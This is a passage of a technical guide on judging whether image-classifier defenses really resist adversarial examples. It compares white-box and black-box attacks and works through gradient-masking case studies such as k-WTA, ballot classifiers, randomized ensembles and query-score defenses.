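On CRDR, by contrast, direct PGD easily beats the transfer attack at every budget. At 16/255, however, BPDA with a U-Net beats direct PGD, leaving 7.98% accuracy compared with 13.93%. Räber and colleagues' settings give BPDA with the U-Net 100 steps and direct PGD only 10, which seems to explain the reversal. In a separate test on 5,000 images, direct PGD left 13.86% accuracy after 10 steps and 2.54% after 100, well below BPDA's result. Räber and colleagues suggest instead that the true gradient becomes less useful when the perturbed images look less like natural ones, but the number of steps is a simpler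 explanation. BPDA also isn't strictly a black-box attack, because it still uses the classifier's own gradients.

The extra steps also strengthen the attack at smaller budgets. At 4/255, CRDR's accuracy was 36.10% after 10 steps of direct PGD and 19.22% after 400. An evaluator who stopped at 10 steps because direct PGD had beaten the transfer attack would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy by about 17 points.

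A long chain of computation can also ruin a gradient. Räber and colleagues tested a defense that compresses each image as a JPEG 50 times. At 8/255, PGD through a differentiable version of all 50 rounds left 67.92% accuracy. When they computed the gradient through a single round instead, accuracy fell to 7.10%. The single round served as a substitute for the full chain and required no training.

BPDA works only if the stand-in approximates the defense well enough. Räber and colleagues also tried a U-Net as the stand-in for a purifier built on a diffusion model, which cleans an image by adding noise and removing it in stages. On 100 images at 8/255, accuracy was 69% under attack and 68% without one. The purifier's developers had already lowered accuracy to 42.15% at 4/255 by averaging real gradients. The U-Net probably couldn't reproduce how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.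 An evaluator who tries BPDA and sees no effect should test the stand-in before crediting the defense.

### Ballot classifiers with no defense

A network can have useless gradients even without a defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For a ResNet-20 trained on clear examples, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero on all 1,000 test images. For a small convolutional network, it was zero on all 500 marked bubbles but on none of the 500 empty ones. For a linear support vector machine, it was never zero.

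The cause was floating-point arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p holds the two class probabilities and y is (1, 0) for a marked bubble. For one marked image, the ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class is then

$$\frac{e^{-48.6}}{e^{49.2}+e^{-48.6}} \;\approx\; 3\times 10^{-43}$$

Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps its full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and many fast routines treat anything smaller as zero. The computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, so p − y and every gradient computed from it were zero. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. Its wrong-class probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ was not rounded to zero, so its gradient was nonzero.

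Distillation causes the same saturation, but here it arose because the networks had become very confident on an easy task. A random start doesn't reliably help, because the gradient can be zero at later steps too. Rerunning a few images in 64-bit arithmetic is a quick way to confirm the diagnosis. This should restore a nonzero gradient for the first ballot image, but not for a network distilled at T = 100, whose wrong-class probabilities can be too small even for 64 bits.

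The usual DLR loss needs a third-largest logit, which a two-class model doesn't have. The study therefore kept only the numerator, the wrong class's logit minus the correct one's. Its gradient is +1 for the wrong class's logit and −1 for the correct one's, however confident the model is. The table shows the ResNet-20's accuracy under Auto-PGD with each loss. One version of the network was trained only on clear marks, and the other was also trained on ambiguous ones.

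| ℓ∞ budget | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, logit difference | With ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | With ambiguous marks, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

These comparisons involve no black-box attack. The warning sign was that accuracy stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel arbitrarily. On the network given ambiguous marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack even rose as the perturbation budget grew.

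Repairing the attack doesn't always change the result much. On the network trained on clear marks, attacking the logit difference found no errors at 4/255 and lowered accuracy by only half a point at 16/255. So the cross-entropy attack's figures at those budgets were about right, even though the attack was useless. A zero gradient invalidates the measurement, but you need a working attack to find out how far off it was.

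An evaluator testing a defense on this task might have blamed the defense for the zero gradients. Running the same attack on an undefended network, as in the controls described earlier, would have prevented that mistake.

### What to report

The headline figure should be the combined robust accuracy over all attacks. The evaluator should also give the white-box result before and after the repair, name the cause, and say which test identified it. For Hyperprior at 4/255, the evaluator would report 78.84% under direct PGD, 48.76% under transfer and 0.98% under BPDA, and explain that the compressor's gradient did no better than noise.

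The white-box attack still needs repair even if the winning black-box attack is added to the test suite. The black-box attack gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but that bound can be far too high because the attack can also miss adversarial examples. For Hyperprior, accuracy under the transfer attack was almost 48 points higher than under BPDA, and thermometer encoding also showed a large gap.

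The enlarged suite would also be unreliable for evaluating later versions of the defense. If the developers change the defense so that the transferred perturbations stop working but its gradients remain useless, both attacks will fail. The black-box attack will no longer beat the white-box attack, and the defense will appear to have improved even if a repaired white-box attack would still break every image.

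After the repair, the evaluator should repeat the image-by-image comparison. If the black-box attack still breaks many images that the white-box attack misses, the white-box attack probably has another fault, as in the evaluations that needed three repairs at once.

Sometimes an evaluator can't fully repair the white-box attack. Defense-GAN replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that the generator itself can produce, so a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged. The real defense searches imperfectly for the closest image, which disrupted the attack. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images, so the measured accuracy was 55%. The evaluator should report the 55% as an upper bound and say that a stronger attack probably exists.

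## What it means when the white-box attack wins

A white-box attack should beat a black-box attack when the model's gradients are useful, but it can also win when they are useless if the black-box attack does even worse.

If the black-box attack wins, that proves the white-box figure for robust accuracy is too high. When the white-box attack wins, as expected, the comparison doesn't lower the upper bound set by that figure, and the true robust accuracy could still be zero.

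A black-box attack can only refute claims of accuracy higher than the accuracy it leaves. If a transfer attack leaves 80% accuracy, it refutes a claim of 85%, but it can't refute a claim of 50%, whether the true figure is 49% or 0%.

How reassuring the normal order is depends on how likely the test was to produce a reversal. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the white-box attack has missed many errors. Let s be the chance of a reversal if it has, and f the chance of a reversal if it hasn't. After a normal result, the probability that the attack missed many errors is

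$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose π is 50% and f is 5%. If s is 90%, a normal result lowers the probability of gradient masking to about 10%. If s is 10%, the probability only falls to about 49%, so the test is of little use.

Nobody can measure s directly, but the images the white-box attack broke give a clue. Each has an error within the budget, so the evaluator can check how many of them the black-box attack also breaks. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the black-box attack broke 290 of the 400 images the white-box attack broke, or 73%. A black-box attack that finds only a few percent of the known errors probably won't find many hidden ones either.

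### k-Winners-Take-All and transfer from a copy

The k-winners-take-all defense (k-WTA), which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, masks gradients on purpose. The version with the best reported results kept a tenth of each layer's outputs.

Because the defense is designed to disrupt gradient attacks, its developers needed other evidence that the model was robust. They ran transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network, which they called "the strongest black-box attack". Tramèr and colleagues disagree in their study of adaptive attacks, because two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations if they start from different random weights. Perturbations therefore often have to be much larger to transfer. The copy presumably masked its own gradients too.

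The evaluation also included no query attacks, and its gradient attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted. Some of them minimized the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, although the developers measured accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm. Those attacks should have done much worse than the ℓ∞ attacks, but they often came within a few percentage points, which suggests that the ℓ∞ attacks were weak as well.

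Tramèr and colleagues tested two k-WTA networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss near an image, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient describes only the stretch the image is on.

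They then averaged gradients over noisy copies of the image, as Pintor and colleagues later did, but used 20,000 copies per step and noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. Over 100 steps, that takes 2 million gradients per image.

| k-WTA network | Robust accuracy reported by its developers | Under averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

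Tramèr and colleagues introduce the idea as a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. But their formula uses the model's own gradients, so the attack counts as white-box in the sense used here. They conclude that k-WTA made adversarial training worse.

A query attack would have exposed the problem with far less computation. This defense prompted AutoAttack's warning, and in Croce and Hein's tests Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 20.44%, 12 points lower than their best gradient attack did. The developers' transfer attacks had not revealed the problem.

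Tramèr and colleagues conclude from this case that, as a rule of thumb, transfer attacks usually can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy, because even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time. The claim for the adversarially trained network was right at that limit, and the claim for the other was far below it. Most published CIFAR-10 robustness claims in Croce and Hein's table are also below 60%, which leaves transfer attacks little room to refute them.

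### A defense that passed with a 42-point margin

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to keep each class's internal features close together and far from those of other classes. They reasoned that this would prevent a small change to an image from moving it into another class's region. They applied this constraint on features at several layers and combined it with PGD training.

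Mustafa and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified 91.89% of clean images correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, it kept 46.7% accuracy under direct white-box PGD and 88.8% under PGD transferred from a VGG-19, an ordinary convolutional network. Because the white-box attack lowered accuracy more, they concluded that the defense doesn't obfuscate gradients. They also noted that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks and that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew.

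The 42-point lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly reflects how little the transfer attack achieved. Direct PGD lowered accuracy by 45 points and the transfer attack by 3, so the transfer attack found at most about 7% of the errors that PGD found. It could only have refuted a claim of robust accuracy above 88.8%.

The VGG-19 perturbations would have passed the control described earlier, because they cut accuracy from 90.80% to 29.1% on an undefended network with the defended model's architecture. They were much less effective against the defended model itself. Perturbations from a PGD-trained surrogate worked better, lowering the defended model's accuracy to 71.72%, but this was still well above the 49.10% under direct PGD in that comparison.

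The direct attack was also weak, because its ten steps of ε/10 could move a pixel by at most ε in total. PGD starts each pixel at a random point in its allowed range, which is 2ε wide, so a pixel that started at one end could get no further than the middle.

Croce and Hein later attacked a model from the same paper at 8/255, a slightly larger budget:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.16% |
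| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 8.16% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 1.13% |
| FAB | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% |
| All four combined | 0.28% |

They list the originally reported robust accuracy as 32.32%, not 46.7%. The clean accuracy also differs from 91.89%, so they may have tested a different version of the model. Both reported figures are far above 0.28%.

Square Attack would have beaten the white-box result of 46.7%, but not the one of 32.32%. In the second comparison, the white-box accuracy is less than two points below the black-box accuracy, and both are at least 32 points too high. On another CIFAR-10 model in the same table, Square Attack left 71.43% accuracy and the combined attacks left 0.26%.

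Mustafa and colleagues may have been mostly right that their model did not mask its gradients. Auto-PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss caused most of the drop in accuracy, so the model's gradients were useful to a properly run attack. The white-box attack's win over the black-box attack was evidence about whether the model masked its gradients, but a model can avoid gradient masking and still not be robust.

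### A differentiable front end

Many of the gradient-masking defenses in earlier sections had an obvious likely cause, such as rounding, JPEG compression or a saturated softmax. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced severe masking without any of these. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and adversarially trained only this front end, with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶ and for at most one pass through the data. The front end returns the image almost unchanged. It is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients pass through a network.

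They also tested randomized ensembles, which pick one of three networks at random for each prediction or gradient computation. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. PGD used 50 steps and five starts. Query-based PGD estimated gradients from differences between outputs, and BPDA ignored the front end when computing gradients.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Query-based PGD | BPDA |
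|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | not run |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ResNet-18s | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | not run |
| Random choice of three, with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

On the single model with a front end, the black-box Square Attack beats white-box PGD by 87 points, a very clear reversal of the expected result. AutoAttack's gradient attacks do better than plain PGD but still leave the model with 75% accuracy.

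The choice of query attack mattered more on ImageNet. A vision transformer with a front end kept 48% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, 21% under Square Attack and 62% under query-based PGD. BPDA succeeded on every image, so the model had no robustness. If query-based PGD had been the only black-box attack, the white-box gradient attacks would have appeared stronger, as they normally do, and the comparison would not have revealed the gradient masking.

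The front end blocks PGD but doesn't affect Square Attack. Choosing a network at random for each query does the opposite, so an ensemble with front ends blocks both. Square Attack keeps a patch if the margin falls, but the next query may go to a different network. Suppose the three networks classify an image correctly with margins of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a patch lowers each margin by 0.05. Once the attack has recorded 0.5 from the least confident network, it rejects this patch whenever the query goes to either of the others, which happens two times in three. It can also accept a patch that raises the margins if the query goes to a less confident network than the one that gave the recorded margin.

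PGD works despite the random choice because the three ResNet-18s share an architecture, and Boytsov and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one usually works on all of them. When they combined three different architectures, plain PGD did much worse.

The query attack became almost useless when they added front ends to classifiers that had already gone through adversarial training. These figures are for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained at 2/255 and attacked at 8/255:

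| Attack | Single model | Randomized ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, plus Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from the classifier without its front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

An evaluation that includes only one kind of black-box attack can miss severe masking. On the ensemble, Square Attack lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points (8 of the 500 images), which is less than the 2.5-point margin of error. Transfer from the bare classifier left accuracy at 18.2%, revealing a reversal of about 74 points that the query attack had almost entirely missed. On k-WTA, the query attack succeeded where transfer from a copy had failed.

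AutoAttack's settings make this mistake easier. Its version for randomized models runs only gradient attacks, so anyone who follows its advice to switch to it no longer runs the query attack. Boytsov and colleagues add that a model accidentally left in training mode behaves like a randomized ensemble, because dropout switches off random neurons.

Averaging the scores over repeated queries reduces the noise, but it is slow and may not be enough. Croce and Hein averaged outputs this way and cut Square Attack to 1,000 steps to save time. On one randomized CIFAR-10 model, Square Attack left 78.61% accuracy, while Auto-PGD left 48.81%. For a small ensemble, attacking each network separately avoids the problem.

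A sweep over ε also revealed the front ends' gradient masking without any black-box attack. The accuracy of the adversarially trained models with front ends fell slowly and stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel arbitrarily.

### Defenses aimed at the black-box attack

Some developers try to stop black-box attacks because their models are available only through an online service, where attackers can't read the weights. That can be a sensible goal, but it makes a white-box win much less informative, because the defense weakens the black-box attack that would have exposed the masking.

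PubDef, a defense from 2024, trains a model to resist transfer attacks from publicly available models. This training doesn't directly teach the model to resist perturbations that can be found only with its own gradient, so it can still misclassify inputs with those perturbations even when transfer attacks from familiar surrogates fail. Ensemble adversarial training had a similar effect on ImageNet.

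Testing such a model with the surrogates from its training mostly measures how well the training worked. A fairer test uses a query attack and surrogates unlike any of those, such as one trained on the defended model's outputs.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, try to stop score-based query attacks. Their method leaves the classifier alone and alters the probabilities it returns. Let ŷ be the original probabilities and f(x) the gap between the two largest, which a query attack tries to shrink. The defense returns different probabilities ỹ, with a gap f̃(x), chosen to solve

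$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \hat y - \tilde y \rVert_1 \le \xi$$

The attacker then follows the slope of f̃, which should point away from the slope of f. A final correction keeps the most likely class the same, so the defense does not reduce accuracy. The limit ξ was 0.5. The solution is approximate because the exact problem is too hard to solve for each query.

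Javeri and colleagues derive how often the altered scores lead random-search attacks such as Square Attack to a wrong decision. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, a very small random step raises one gap and lowers the other with probability at least θ/π. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was between 25 and 28 degrees, which gives an error rate of about 15%. On ten ImageNet images, many of the angles were near 50 degrees, which gives about 28%. These angles are below 90 degrees, so the altered gradient still points partly in a useful direction, and by this measure the defense slows an attack without reversing it.

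In the experiments, attackers could make at most 1,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the defense cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71%, and that of SignAttack, another query attack, from 98.97% to 14.53%. Against an ImageNet transformer, two versions of Square Attack adapted to such defenses succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of images.

The defense doesn't change the classifier's robust accuracy, because it leaves every predicted label the same. Every adversarial example for the bare classifier therefore also fools the defended model. The images behind the 99.38% success rate still work, so robust accuracy is at most 0.62%. Running Square Attack through the defense would give an estimate of 69.29%. Decision-based attacks are unaffected because they don't use the probabilities.

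Javeri and colleagues didn't set out to provide white-box robustness, and extra queries may be a real obstacle for an attacker who can't see the weights. But their defense makes the probabilities less reliable. On ImageNet, the average ℓ1 change was 0.58, equivalent to moving 29% of the total probability from some classes to others.

If an evaluator runs both attacks through the defense, both can fail even on a classifier with no robustness. The defense computes the new probabilities with a numerical optimizer outside the neural network, so PGD gets no usable gradient from them and Square Attack gets misleading scores. An evaluator can avoid this by attacking the classifier's original logits and testing the resulting images on the complete system. This matters even more if the classifier itself masks gradients, because a query attack on the original logits may be the only attack that reveals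 the masking.

### Square Attack as evidence for an activation-scaling defense

Developers still support new defenses by showing that white-box attacks beat black-box ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* does this for A3, a module that scales down some of a network's internal activations, by reporting that the black-box Square Attack was less effective than white-box attacks. A3 also uses a differentiable mask instead of the top-k selection that caused problems in k-WTA, but the differentiable front end shows that differentiability isn't enough to rule out gradient masking.

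Several attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255 show how far we can rely on the argument. The last row is for the network trained with A3 but tested with the module switched off.

| Model | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner's attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| With A3 | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |

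A3 improves robust accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching the module on at test time adds 8.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under PGD therefore comes from errors that PGD misses and stronger attacks find. PGD's loss function may be the cause, since the module makes much less difference under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Square Attack should do worse than AutoAttack's gradient attacks if those attacks work properly on this model, so its weaker result modestly supports the 47.28% figure. It does not support the 57.01% figure, which AutoAttack has already refuted. An attack designed for A3 might still do better. It could compute its gradients with the module switched off, as BPDA does with preprocessing, and then test the images with the module on.
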